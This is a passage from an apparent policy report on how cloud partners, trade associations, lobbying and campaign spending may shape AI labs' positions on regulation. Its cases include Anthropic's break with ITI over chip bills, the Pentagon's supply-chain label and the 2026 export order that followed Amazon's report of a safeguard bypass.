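A cloud company with too few chips has to decide who gets them first. Anthropic warned in its prospectus, quoted by Lichtenberg, that its cloud providers may put their own needs, or those of other customers, "including competitors in which they have invested", ahead of Anthropic's. Amazon, for example, could give OpenAI a new building full of Trainium chips before it gave Anthropic one. Microsoft faces a similar choice among OpenAI, Anthropic and its own models.

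The minimum payments give Anthropic only partial protection. According to Sean, Anthropic pays only as the provider delivers the capacity. If Amazon is late, Anthropic doesn't pay for the undelivered capacity but still loses the sales it would have made.

Computing and infrastructure cost Anthropic 55% of its revenue in the first half of 2026, according to *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic* (Zinner, 2026). On average, each $1 billion of computing went with about $1.8 billion of revenue. If a partner delivered $1 billion of capacity too late and Anthropic could not replace it, Anthropic would save $1 billion but lose about $1.8 billion in revenue, plus any customers who switched to Gemini and stayed. This estimate is rough because Anthropic uses some of its computers for training, which brings in revenue only later.

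The delivery of computing capacity is the most worrying channel of influence, because a cloud partner could use it without saying so. Data centres run late for many innocent reasons, such as a missing transformer or a delayed shipment of memory. If a delivery were late after a dispute over a proposed law, an outsider could not tell whether the partner had delayed it deliberately. No such case is on public record.

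SpaceX could probably threaten to withdraw computing capacity from Anthropic at shorter notice than Amazon or Google, which have promised it capacity for years to come. Anthropic (2026) announced in May that it had signed an agreement to use chips in SpaceX's Colossus data centres. The research firm PitchBook (2026) reported that either side could end the contract with 90 days' notice, and estimated that an emergency move to other computers would cost Anthropic $3 billion to $5 billion. SpaceX also owns xAI, which competes with Anthropic, and SpaceX's chief executive, Elon Musk, lobbies on AI himself.

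### Exclusivity

Microsoft had the most influence over OpenAI when their contract barred OpenAI from using other cloud providers. Microsoft became OpenAI's exclusive cloud provider about four years after its first investment in 2019 and dropped the exclusivity clause in January 2025, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI and Microsoft revise the terms of their AI partnership* (2026). Until then, a serious dispute with Microsoft would have put OpenAI's only large supply of computing power at risk.

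The January 2025 change let OpenAI get computing capacity from other providers, subject to Microsoft's right of first refusal, but Microsoft (2025) said at the time that OpenAI's API would remain exclusive to Azure through 2030. That restriction ended in April 2026. Until then, a bank that kept all its data on AWS, for example, could not buy the models there, so OpenAI had to persuade it to use a second cloud or lose the sale.

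Microsoft considered enforcing the exclusivity clause over OpenAI's deal with Amazon, but that dispute was about sales. No report connects the clause to OpenAI's statements on licensing, liability or exports.

Microsoft still gets OpenAI's products first on Azure in most cases, but being first is worth much less than being the only seller. Microsoft also kept its licence to OpenAI's models, which is more valuable than being first. Because OpenAI cannot simply withdraw its models in a dispute, Microsoft has less to lose from one than an ordinary reseller would.

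Anthropic, which trains and sells Claude on more than one cloud, never gave a single company this much.

### Resale

Amazon, Google and Microsoft have a strong position in selling Claude. Customers who bought it through their accounts with these cloud companies supplied about 44% of Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026. Large companies often prefer to buy this way because they have already approved the cloud company as a supplier and committed to spending a certain amount with it.

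A cloud company could ask for a larger fee, recommend its own model first or, at the extreme, stop selling Claude. According to Anthropic's prospectus, the arrangements also give cloud companies "visibility into our pricing and commercial terms across the platforms they operate". If Google can see that an insurer pays $20 million a year for Claude, it knows roughly what to charge for Gemini, but this does little to help it change Anthropic's view of a bill.

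This dependence may have peaked. The marketplaces' share was 48% in the first half of the year, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic S-1 Shows Google’s $10 Billion Option* (2026). Anthropic's revenue was $16.3 billion in that half and $16.8 billion in the third quarter, so the third-quarter share must have been about 40% for the nine-month share to fall to 44%. One quarter is weak evidence of a trend, though, and 40% is still a large share of revenue to collect through companies that sell competing models.

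If Amazon delisted Claude to punish Anthropic, it would lose the fees it earns from the model, and some customers would move to Google Cloud or Azure, where they could still buy Claude. Quietly changing what its salespeople recommend would cost Amazon less and be much harder to prove. Neither is publicly known to have happened in connection with a policy dispute.

### Contract clauses on lobbying

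No known clause in the 33 exhibits that Anthropic filed in October 2026 requires it to consult a partner before taking a position on a law, forbids it to criticise a law the partner supports, or covers lobbying or cooperation with regulators. A consultation requirement or a ban on criticism would be the simplest evidence of influence.

This evidence is weaker than it sounds. Rijo's list of the exhibits includes five financing agreements with Amazon, Google and Broadcom, a chip lease and an investors' rights agreement. It does not include the main contracts under which Amazon and Google rent out computers and resell Claude, which would be more likely to contain a rule about public statements. Commercial contracts often stop each side from using the other's name in a press release, for example, but such a rule would not control lobbying.

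Anthropic also removed parts of the agreements it did file. Securities rules let a company leave out information that it treats as confidential and considers immaterial to investors. The known omissions are mostly prices, targets and quantities. Those documents are unlikely to hide a veto over Anthropic's lobbying, because a veto would be hard to call immaterial for a company that advertises its positions on safety. A weaker duty to consult might be easier to leave out.

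### What the competition authorities found

Two governments have seen contracts that are not public. In January 2025, the staff of the US Federal Trade Commission published a report on Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI and on Amazon's and Google's partnerships with Anthropic. They found that the cloud companies had acquired equity, revenue-sharing rights, and certain consultation, control and exclusivity rights. The labs had to spend much of the money they received on their partner's cloud. The staff worried that these terms could make it harder for a lab to switch suppliers and could give the cloud company sensitive information that its competitors did not have.

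A right of consultation might well affect lobbying, because a partner that hears about a decision early has time to try to influence it. But the staff were studying competition. They did not accuse the companies of breaking the law, and they described no case in which a partner had used its rights to change a lab's position on legislation.

The UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) considered the narrower legal question of whether it could review the partnerships as mergers. It can do so if one company gains at least "material influence" over another's policy, a lower level of power than control. Its decisions on the three main partnerships differed.

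| Partnership | Decision | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon and Anthropic | September 2024 | Anthropic's UK business was too small for a review, so the CMA did not rule on influence |
| Google and Anthropic | November 2024 | Google had not gained material influence |
| Microsoft and OpenAI | March 2025 | Microsoft had had material influence since 2019, but had not moved up to control |

"Policy" here means commercial policy, such as what a company sells and how it competes. The CMA did not decide whether Microsoft influenced OpenAI's views on licensing, and a company could have a great deal of influence over a lab's commercial policy and none over its political views, or the reverse. The results are still useful as a ranking. The CMA found that Microsoft had influence over OpenAI, which had long depended on one cloud company, but found no influence by Google over Anthropic, which had two.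 Both Anthropic decisions are partly out of date because they came before the very large contracts of 2026.

### Keeping quiet without a threat

There is no public case of a partner using any of these channels to influence a policy position. A critic could reply that successful influence would not be publicly visible. A lab that knows a letter would annoy Amazon may never write it, even if Amazon never raises the subject. The political scientist Carl Friedrich called this the rule of anticipated reactions in the 1930s.

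Anthropic told investors that its conflicts of interest with partners who are also its customers, distributors and competitors are "difficult to fully anticipate or mitigate". According to Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic IPO filing warns of ‘political backlash’ over AI safety*, the company also warned that its positions on AI regulation and safety could bring political backlash, including investigations, selective enforcement, and worse treatment in government contracts or in visa decisions for its staff.

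*Anthropic warns government pressure could hurt customer ties ahead of IPO* (The News International, 2026) reported that Anthropic told investors the government's attitude could also damage its relationships with customers and partners. A partner might therefore want Anthropic to be quieter even about a bill that did not affect the partner, to avoid a fight with officials who buy the partner's cloud services.

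Risk warnings do not prove much by themselves, because a company preparing to sell shares has good legal reasons to list everything that might go wrong. Mowshowitz calls such filings mostly repetitive boilerplate. Anthropic also wrote that it expected to continue its political advocacy, and Google still bought more shares.

If a lab's silence counts as evidence for the theory of anticipated reactions, its public statements should be able to count against the theory. A fair version would predict that a lab stays quiet when its partner cares a lot about an issue and the lab has few alternatives to that partner. Anthropic's support for the diffusion rule in April 2025 is evidence against that version, because the rule mattered to Amazon and Google, Anthropic needed their computers, and it had not yet made its deal with Microsoft.

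The usual explanation for this kind of freedom is that Anthropic has several suppliers. If Amazon punished Anthropic by withholding computing capacity, Google or Microsoft could take some of the business. This explanation is convincing over several years but less so over several months, because new data centres take time to build and software written for Amazon's Trainium chips must be adapted to run on Google's TPUs. Anthropic orders capacity well ahead of need, so a supplier that failed to deliver could do a lot of damage before a competitor replaced it.

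A supply dispute that damaged Anthropic would also hurt Amazon. Amazon could absorb the loss of Anthropic's minimum payments, which equal only about 1.5% of Amazon's annual revenue by Cape Fear Advisors' calculation. But on 30 September Amazon valued its holdings in Anthropic at $238.7 billion. If a dispute cut that value by a tenth, Amazon would lose about $24 billion, more than two years of Anthropic's minimum payments. That loss would far outweigh what Amazon could gain on most bills by getting Anthropic to change one policy letter.

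OpenAI had much less protection from a partner's influence in 2023 and 2024, when it relied on one cloud provider, Microsoft, under an exclusive contract. It is reasonable to worry that OpenAI adjusted its policy positions in those years to what it expected Microsoft to want. This is hard to test because the two companies mostly agreed in public and OpenAI usually had its own reasons for its positions.

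Having three suppliers helps a lab less when all three want the same thing. Amazon, Google and Microsoft would all have had to carry out strict identity checks on cloud customers, so a lab that campaigned for the checks could not have escaped their annoyance by switching between them. Still, any supplier that retaliated would have risked losing business to the other two. The labs have said very little about the federal proposals for such checks. They may have been avoiding trouble with their suppliers, or may not have cared about a rule that would have placed almost no burden on them.

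## Trade associations, joint letters and political spending

A trade association collects dues from companies in an industry and lobbies for them. A lab that does not want to argue with its suppliers, or a cloud company that does not want to argue with a governor, can let an association do it. Associations also give labs and their cloud partners a regular place to discuss pending laws in private.

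### How eighty companies reach one position

The Information Technology Industry Council (ITI), which opposed the three chip bills, has 80 members. In a letter to congressional leaders, ITI (2025) called itself "a consensus-driven organization" and said the letter gave its members' collective opinion, "not the position of any one company".

A trade association can reach consensus without every member agreeing. Suppose 12 of 80 members would lose money under a bill, 65 do not care and 3 support it. The 12 ask for a letter against the bill, and the 65 say nothing. If the 3 supporters object only mildly, the association can send the letter and fairly call it the consensus.

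Members do not have equal say. Association Insight's *Information Technology Industry Council*, a directory entry, puts ITI's revenue at $20.5 million in 2021 and lists membership fees of no more than $25,000. Eighty companies paying $25,000 each would contribute only $2 million, so either the largest members pay much more than the listed fees or ITI has other income. Large companies also hold many of the seats on governing bodies. CCIA's *Board of Directors & Executives* lists a Google executive and an Amazon executive, who is vice chairman. The chief legal officers of Google and Amazon sit on the Executive Council of TechNet, another technology association.

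Trade associations also give their members information. TechNet advertises that its lobbyists tell members about the status of bills and "the stakeholders involved". A lab could learn this way that Amazon disliked a bill before Amazon said anything publicly.

### Who belongs to what

The table shows the five companies' memberships in six groups. A dash means no membership is on record, but the company may still be a member.

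| Group | OpenAI | Microsoft | Anthropic | Google | Amazon |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ITI | Member (September 2026) | Member (March 2026) | Left in September 2026 | Member (September 2026) | Member (2026) |
| BSA | Joined July 2024 | Member (July 2024) | – | – | – |
| TechNet | Joined, date unclear | – | Joined, date unclear | Executive Council (2026) | Executive Council (2026) |
| CCIA | – | – | – | Board | Board |
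| Chamber of Progress | – | – | – | Partner (2026) | Partner (2026) |
| Frontier Model Forum | Founder, July 2023 | Founder, July 2023 | Founder, July 2023 | Founder, July 2023 | Joined May 2024 |

Unlike the other groups, the Frontier Model Forum was set up to work on safety research and common practices, and its founding companies said at its launch that it would not lobby.

When an association's letter stands in for a missing company position, it matters whether the company had joined before the letter was written. *BSA Announces OpenAI as Newest Member* (Chon, 2024) reported that OpenAI joined BSA in July 2024 to expand its influence in Washington. BSA had already commented on the federal proposal for identity checks on cloud customers, so its comment is at most evidence of Microsoft's view.

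Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic is on record as a member of CCIA or Chamber of Progress. When they endorsed the Illinois audit law, they therefore opposed their investors' trade associations but, as far as the record shows, none of their own.

### ITI and Anthropic

Anthropic's dispute with ITI was different, because ITI was lobbying in Anthropic's name too.

In its September 2025 letter, ITI called the GAIN AI Act "overly broad". The bill would have given American buyers first claim on advanced chips. ITI also opposed the Chip Security Act as then written, arguing that Chinese chipmakers could advertise their own products as free of tracking. It asked Congress to study location checks first and to give BIS, the Commerce Department's export-control bureau, more money to enforce existing rules.

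Microsoft publicly supported the GAIN AI Act two months after that letter. AppleInsider named Microsoft as an ITI member in March 2026, and it was very probably a member in 2025 too. Unless Microsoft changed its mind in those two months, it disagreed with ITI's collective position.

Anthropic's disagreement with ITI was also public. Chhabra (2025), testifying for Anthropic before a Senate committee that December, called access to advanced chips and chipmaking tools the most important factor within America's control that could let China catch up.

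Mike Flynn, a senior vice president at ITI, put the group's case to the Senate Banking Committee the following June (Flynn, 2026, *Written Testimony of Mike Flynn*). To support its warning that foreign customers would distrust tracked chips, he cited European fears of an American "kill switch". He also said Congress should leave the details of export controls to BIS, because a law that fixed them for years could not keep up with the technology.

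Flynn's position on chipmaking machines was closer to Anthropic's. He warned that China was buying lithography equipment from America's allies and using it to make AI chips, and he wanted joint controls with those allies. But ITI opposed the MATCH Act, which would put American controls on the allies' companies if their governments refused to cooperate.

Flynn's testimony also shows how Anthropic benefited from its membership. He asked Congress for two things Anthropic wanted: more money for CAISI, the government's AI testing centre, and action against distillation by foreign rivals. He also cited programmes run by Anthropic and OpenAI as examples of members' good work on cybersecurity. Anthropic's reputation therefore helped support testimony that opposed a kind of chip control Anthropic favoured.

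On 3 September 2026, ITI wrote to the House and Senate armed services committees to oppose the three chip bills. Axios' *Anthropic breaks from major tech group over chips* reported the next week that Anthropic, which supported the bills, was ending its ITI membership. An ITI spokesperson attributed the departure to "the broad consensus position of the ITI membership" and said that the members were "aligned", which can only have been true of the remaining members.

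Google and OpenAI were among them. They may have agreed with the letter, cared too little about the bills to argue, or disagreed and lost.

Anthropic's allies on the bills included conservative policy groups. According to Semafor, American Compass, Heritage Action and the Foundation for American Innovation wrote to House leaders to demand that the bills stay in.

By leaving ITI, Anthropic gave up membership in a group that had defended it only six months earlier. In March, as the Pentagon was moving to label Anthropic a supply-chain risk after a contract dispute, ITI wrote to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth that it was "concerned", according to Reuters' *Big Tech group tells Pentagon's Hegseth they are 'concerned'* (2026). ITI, CCIA, SIIA and TechNet later filed a joint brief in Anthropic's lawsuit over the label.

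A company can benefit from a letter without signing it. The Pentagon letter, for example, gave Anthropic support that sounded less self-interested than its own complaint. Other technology companies that sell to the military also benefited, because the same thing could happen to them, and none of them had to criticise Hegseth under its own name. CCIA kept up the argument after Anthropic lost an appeal in September, according to *Tech Industry Concerned by DC Court Ruling in Pentagon Anthropic Dispute* (Jones, 2026).

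The cloud companies benefit in the same way on remote access. None of them has a recorded position on the November 2026 rule about renting chips to Chinese companies, but in its 2025 letter, ITI warned that the Remote Access Security Act could harm American competitiveness and asked for narrower wording. Amazon, Google and Microsoft would all have welcomed this request, whether or not they prompted it.

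Because Anthropic also lobbies directly, it can leave an association and still make its case to lawmakers. On 10 February 2026 Dario Amodei met Senator Elizabeth Warren, who announced afterwards that she would introduce a bipartisan bill to ban sales of certain AI chips to China, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO's Hill blitz boosts China chip ban* (2026). In October, Politico reported that Anthropic was quietly offering lawmakers its own safety bill. According to Lansing's account of that report, the bill would let the government block a model that posed an imminent risk of killing more than 50 people.

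### What membership is worth as evidence

A company's own statement is the best evidence of its view, and its signature on a joint letter is nearly as good. A seat on an association's board is weaker evidence, because the board decides many questions and can outvote any one member. Ordinary membership shows very little about a company's view of any single bill.

Senator Ted Cruz's AI framework included the SANDBOX Act, which would let AI companies apply for waivers from federal rules. The Senate Commerce Committee's *List of Supporting Organizations of Sen. Cruz's AI Framework* names Microsoft, along with ITI, TechNet and other associations. It does not name OpenAI, Anthropic, Google or Amazon, although each has belonged to at least one of those associations. Microsoft clearly supported the framework. The other four may have too, but an association's name on the list is not enough to give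 any of them a score.

Resigning from a trade association is much stronger evidence of a company's policy position than belonging to one. By leaving ITI, Anthropic gave up a useful ally and rejected a position that ITI had taken on behalf of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, Anthropic's three cloud suppliers.

### The letter on open-weight models

In an open letter on 24 July 2026, technology companies led by Nvidia and Microsoft asked policymakers to support open-weight models, which anyone can download and run on their own computers (Fortune, 2026). The companies were worried that the government might restrict such models on safety grounds.

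Xinhua's *Tech companies, organizations urge U.S. support for open-weight AI models* (2026) summarises the signers' argument. They accepted that open weights carry "real and distinct risks", since a developer cannot recall a model once people have copied it. But they thought defenders against cyberattacks needed models as good as the attackers', and that relying on a few closed models would create single points of failure. They also defended distillation as a common technique and asked lawmakers to target only its unlawful uses.

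OpenAI, Google and Anthropic did not initially sign the open-weights letter. The Next Web's *The AI giants just broke with OpenAI and Anthropic on open weights* pointed out that these three, as the leading sellers of closed models, would gain most from a crackdown on open weights. Google and OpenAI then signed over the weekend, according to Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026). By early August the letter had 235 signers, including Amazon. Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*, credited Microsoft with shepherding it.

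All three cloud companies had a commercial reason to sign. Suppose a bank that spends $10 million a year on Claude through AWS switches to an open model that it runs on AWS computers. Anthropic loses the sale, while Amazon loses its fee on Claude but charges the bank for the computers. Google and Microsoft would be in a similar position, although Google would also risk losing Gemini sales.

OpenAI signed within days of Microsoft and may have been following its partner. Google, which has no such tie to Microsoft, signed the same weekend, so OpenAI and Google may instead not have wanted their absence to be noticed.

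Anthropic still did not sign, although Amazon, Google and Microsoft all owned part of it by then. The passage on distillation may have been one reason, but OpenAI signed even though it, like Anthropic, had complained of distillation by Chinese rivals.

Anthropic accepted the letter's main request but would not sign on to the rest. A few days after the letter came out, Anthropic said it opposed blanket bans on open-weight models, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic and Nvidia come out against blanket bans on open-weight AI models* (2026). Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic's open-weights silence after its own Fable 5 ban*, had noted that Anthropic made much the same case in June, when the government forced Anthropic's own model off the market.

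### Lobbying disclosures

US law requires companies that lobby the federal government to report every quarter how much they spent, which bills and issues they raised, and which bodies they contacted. They do not have to say whether they supported a bill or how much they spent on it. If Anthropic and an opponent of the Chip Security Act both listed the bill, their entries could look identical.

In its filings, OpenAI reported spending about $260,000 in 2023 and $1.76 million in 2024. Anthropic reported about $280,000 and $720,000 for the same years. Each lab spent roughly $3 million in 2025.

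In 2024 Amazon spent about $19 million on lobbying, Google about $15 million and Microsoft about $10 million. Together they spent nearly 18 times as much as OpenAI and Anthropic combined. Those totals also cover taxes, privacy, government contracts and many other subjects, and the filings do not show how much went to AI. Trade associations report their own spending separately and do not divide it among their members.

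The filings also identify the outside lobbying firms each company hires. A firm that worked for both Anthropic and Amazon would know a lot about both companies' plans and have a reason to steer them away from a public fight. But large Washington firms have many technology clients, so a shared firm would be only weak evidence of coordination.

### Campaign money

Federal law bars companies from giving their own money to candidates for Congress. Companies and their executives may give unlimited amounts to groups that campaign independently of the candidates.

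In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, a group that supports candidates who favour AI safeguards. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, and his wife Anna had given $25 million to Leading the Future, which campaigns for a single national framework and against stricter state laws. The investment firm Andreessen Horowitz was another main donor to Leading the Future.

The Brockmans' donation was personal, so it does not show OpenAI's position the way Anthropic's donation shows Anthropic's. It is still relevant because Greg Brockman, as OpenAI's president, has a say in what the company does.

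Neither donation came from a cloud partner. Amazon agreed to invest in OpenAI in the same month that Anthropic made its donation, which left Amazon with stakes in two labs when the labs or their leaders were funding opposite sides. In its prospectus, quoted by Lansing, Anthropic told investors to expect political activity that includes "contributions, advocacy, or support of political organizations".

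### What policy experts told researchers

Wei, Ezell and colleagues interviewed 17 AI policy experts about how the industry influences American regulation for *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (2024). They were studying regulatory capture, in which companies turn rules meant to benefit the public to their own advantage. Fifteen experts mentioned agenda-setting, or influencing which problems officials think about, 13 mentioned advocacy such as lobbying, and 10 mentioned influence over academic research.

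ITI's testimony is a good example of agenda-setting. Flynn described AI as a "stack" of layers, from chips and data centres to models and applications, and argued that a rule on models would also affect how cloud companies allocate computers and plan new sites. He is right, but his argument also encourages senators to treat a rule for Anthropic as a threat to Amazon, which gives the two companies a common cause.

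Several interested companies can also fund the same research. ITIF, a Washington think tank, lists Alphabet, Amazon, Anthropic, Microsoft and ITI among supporters that gave it more than $10,000 in a year. ITI's 2025 letter cited ITIF for a claim about the technology sector's share of the economy. The claim may well be correct, but the letter does not mention that ITI helps fund ITIF.

The study interviewed only 17 experts and counted how many mentioned each kind of influence, not how often each kind worked. It also dealt with companies' influence on the government, and the interviews provide little evidence about a cloud partner's influence on a lab.

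### Antitrust limits on joint positions

The Sherman Act of 1890 forbids competitors from making agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Competitors may still lobby together, even for a law that would hurt their rivals. The Supreme Court established this in a 1961 case about railroads that had campaigned for laws against truckers. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google can therefore jointly ask Congress for mandatory safety tests, but an agreement among themselves to delay their next models by six months could be illegal.

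The protection for lobbying does not cover everything an association does. In *Allied Tube v. Indian Head* (1988), makers of steel electrical conduit recruited 230 people to join a private standards association and vote against plastic conduit. The Supreme Court held that this was not protected as lobbying, although many governments routinely adopted the association's code. AI companies would similarly risk losing the protection if they used a private safety standard to shut out a competitor.

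On 18 September 2026 chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Elon Musk's SpaceXAI. They alleged that the companies' leaders had made an illegal agreement by publicly supporting a slowdown in AI development, according to the Associated Press. The subscribers will need more evidence than similar speeches, because companies can reach the same view separately and may ask the government for the same law. Evidence of a private promise to slow down would make their case much stronger.

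Fear of such suits is one reason to want an antitrust exemption. *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (Gold, 2026) reported on one attempt the day before the subscribers sued. An exemption could make real safety cooperation easier, but it could also give competitors cover to agree on matters that have little to do with safety.

Google's position is especially delicate because it both invests in Anthropic and competes with it. If the two companies discussed what to say about slowing AI, the subscribers could use their messages as evidence of an agreement. If the judge lets the case proceed, the subscribers can demand such messages, and some might become public.

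## When a partner talks to the government about a lab

Lobbyists and trade associations mostly talk to officials about laws. A cloud partner can also warn them about a lab's products, which it knows well because it hosts and sells them. Officials may take the warning seriously because the partner would lose money if the lab got into trouble.

Anthropic's partners talked to the government about the company twice in 2026. In March they helped Anthropic after the Pentagon labelled it a supply-chain risk. In June a warning from Amazon helped prompt an order that took Anthropic's two newest models offline for more than two weeks.

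### The Pentagon's label

Anthropic signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon in July 2025, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026). The contract barred the military from using Claude for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans. In January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told his department to put "any lawful use" language into its AI contracts.

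Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Challenge to Pentagon's Supply Chain Risk Label* (2026) cites a court opinion for the dates of what followed. Hegseth met Dario Amodei on 24 February and gave Anthropic until the 27th to accept the new language. Anthropic refused on the 26th. Hegseth formally declared Claude a supply-chain risk on 3 March, and on 6 March the department ordered its staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days.

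The government had never used this label against an American company. Defence contractors could no longer use Claude on Pentagon work, but Fortune (2026) reported that it was unclear how broadly the department would interpret the rule. Microsoft, Amazon and Google all sell to the military and also sell Claude. If the rule had barred contractors from any business with Anthropic, they would have had to give up either their military sales or Claude.

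Microsoft, Google and Amazon all kept selling Claude. Microsoft told CNN, in a report carried by KQ2, that its lawyers had studied the label and concluded that it could keep selling Claude to every customer except the Pentagon. Google and Amazon took the same view on 6 March, according to *Tech giants say Anthropic tools will remain available for nondefense work* (2026). The Decoder's *Despite Pentagon ban, Google, AWS, and Microsoft stick with Anthropic's AI models* noted that Amazon still offered Claude even on GovCloud, its separate cloud for government work.

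These short statements were probably the most valuable help Anthropic got. Customers who bought Claude through the three clouds supplied nearly half of Anthropic's revenue at the time. If the clouds had dropped Claude, some of those customers would have bought directly from Anthropic, but others would have switched to a model their cloud still sold.

Microsoft went further and submitted a brief on 10 March, the day after Anthropic sued, asking the court to block the label temporarily (Microsoft, 2026). Microsoft warned of "substantial and wide-ranging costs and risks" (quoted in Bishop, 2026, *Microsoft’s brief in Anthropic case shows new alliance*) and supported Anthropic's limits on surveillance and weapons.

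Neither Amazon nor Google is on record as filing its own brief, although both own much larger stakes in Anthropic than Microsoft does. Their trade associations filed instead. Microsoft may have filed its own because it had built Claude into Microsoft 365 and GitHub, and it probably did not want to remove Claude from the versions it sold to the Pentagon.

The Pentagon had designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk under two separate laws, so Anthropic sued in two courts. A federal judge in San Francisco found one designation unlawful in August, but on 25 September an appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one. CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) called the appeals court's ruling troubling because it left contractors less certain about what could count as a supply-chain risk.

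### From the release to the ban

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which share one underlying model, on Tuesday 9 June. Fable was for the public and had strong safeguards against use in cyberattacks. Mythos had fewer safeguards and went only to trusted organisations that would use it to defend software.

The administration was already wary of Anthropic. Axios' *They screwed us* (2026) reports that the White House said it had threatened the lab with export controls a couple of weeks earlier, after a foreign company with ties to the Chinese Communist Party got access to an earlier version of Mythos. A person close to Anthropic said the lab had cut off the foreign company without any such threat.

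Soon after the release, Amazon researchers found a way past one of Fable's safeguards. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026), the fullest account of that week, says Amazon promptly told Anthropic. On Thursday 11 June, Andy Jassy, Amazon's chief executive, mentioned the finding on a call with White House officials about something else. They encouraged him to take it to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who was leading the government's response to Mythos. Jassy spoke to Bessent the same day and added that he was worried about the hacking abilities of every lab's best models.

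In Politico's slightly different version, republished as *Inside What Led the White House to Slap Export Controls on Anthropic* (2026), a person familiar with Amazon's discussions said the company was answering the administration's request for feedback. The two versions may describe the same events, since officials did ask Jassy to speak to Bessent. At least five other companies also called senior officials that evening or the next morning, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), which did not name them.

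Senior officials met on Friday morning. A White House official told Politico that the government had checked Amazon's findings with the National Security Agency (NSA). According to an Anthropic source, the government told the company at 1 p.m. that it had 90 minutes to take both models down. Amodei argued over three calls that the problem was not serious enough to justify this.

The Commerce Department's order, which arrived at 5:21 p.m., barred Anthropic from giving any foreign national access to either model without a licence. Under US export rules, letting a foreigner use controlled technology inside the United States can count as exporting it, so the order covered a Canadian engineer in Anthropic's San Francisco office as well as a customer in Toronto. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, and by about 10 p.m. it had disabled both models for everyone.

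A senior White House official said the administration had spent hours "begging" Anthropic to cooperate. A person close to Anthropic said there had been no begging, only the deadline. Both accounts could be partly right, because the two sides had time for a long argument after the ultimatum. The deadline would have passed at about 2:30 p.m., almost three hours before the order arrived.

### How the ban ended

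Anthropic's technical staff were in Washington by Sunday 14 June. Bracy reported in *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic* that nearly 80 security executives and experts wrote to the government asking it to lift the order. By Tuesday the talks had reached an impasse.

On 26 June the government let Anthropic restore Mythos to a group of American organisations. Four days later Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told the company in a letter that a licence was "no longer required" for either Mythos or Fable (*U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, Cybersecurity News, 2026). Fable was back on 1 July. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) described the result as a fragile truce.

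In *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic promised to give government officials earlier access to its most capable models and their safeguards, tell them quickly about serious bypasses, and provide staff and computing power for joint research. It had also added a safeguard against the bypass Amazon found.

### What the companies confirmed

Anthropic has publicly confirmed that the order followed a report by Amazon researchers, but Amazon has not. Its spokesperson said it was "not uncommon for governments to seek our counsel on potential security risks" and that Amazon did not share the details. The wording suggests that the government asked first, but the spokesperson did not say so.

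David Sacks, the White House's former AI adviser, publicly gave the administration's side. He wrote that a trusted partner of both Anthropic and the government had found the bypass, and that Amodei had refused to fix it or withdraw the model (Nolan, 2026, *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down*). A source close to Anthropic told Axios that the company had not refused to resolve the issue.

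Everything known about Jassy's calls comes from unnamed people. Several news organisations reported the calls from their own sources, so the calls almost certainly happened, but their purpose is less certain. The detail that Jassy raised the finding on a call about something else comes from two people familiar with Amazon, who had a reason to make the company look good.

### Little change between the companies

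No change to the terms of the partnership has been made public. Anthropic said on 30 June that it would bring Fable back to AWS as quickly as possible. In mid-June, GeekWire reported that Amazon had invested a total of $13 billion. By the November listing the total was about $18 billion, so Amazon seems to have invested another $5 billion after the episode.

Anthropic did not change its policy position either. On the night of the order, it repeated in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a legal process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". It said the order did not meet that standard. Two days earlier, it had published its plan for a law that would create such a process. Amazon has no recorded position on when the government should be able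 to withdraw a model.

The main new joint project was a common technical scale for how serious a bypass is, which Anthropic, Amazon, Microsoft and Google began drafting. The rating would depend on how much the bypass adds to what attackers can already do, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much work an attack still takes, and how easily other people could discover it. Adam Gleave, who runs the AI safety research group FAR.AI, complained in Axios' *Anthropic-U.S. battle highlights AI power struggle* (2026) that the government's approach felt "very ad hoc". With an agreed scale, a partner reporting a minor problem could tell officials how minor it was.

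### Why Amazon might have warned the government

Amazon may simply have found a security problem and reported it. It apparently told Anthropic first, and other companies had concerns too. But Chris Wysopal, a co-founder of the security company Veracode, said in *Anthropic's IPO pitch has a new problem* (Roytburg, 2026) that the usual practice is to tell the developer and let it fix the flaw. Jassy spoke to Bessent two days after the release, which left Anthropic little time for a fix. Several outside experts also doubted that the finding was dangerous. Their doubts count against the government's response more than against Amazon, since an honest report can concern a minor problem.

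Roytburg also quotes analysts who suspected commercial rivalry. David Linthicum said Amazon "will view Anthropic as the enemy in many cases", because the two sell competing models. Dion Hinchcliffe thought Amazon was behind in building the best model and so would not suffer much if the leader had a setback.

The financial evidence is strongly against this explanation. Investors had recently valued Anthropic at $965 billion, and Amazon owned roughly 15% of it. If the order had cut Anthropic's value by a tenth, Amazon would have lost about $14.5 billion. Even with a full 5% stake in OpenAI, Amazon would have needed OpenAI's value to rise by $290 billion to recover that loss. Amazon's own Nova models were too far behind to win many of Claude's customers. Sabotaging Anthropic would also have been especially expensive then because Anthropic was preparing to list its shares, and Fortune had written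 a week earlier that Amazon and Google stood to win especially big.

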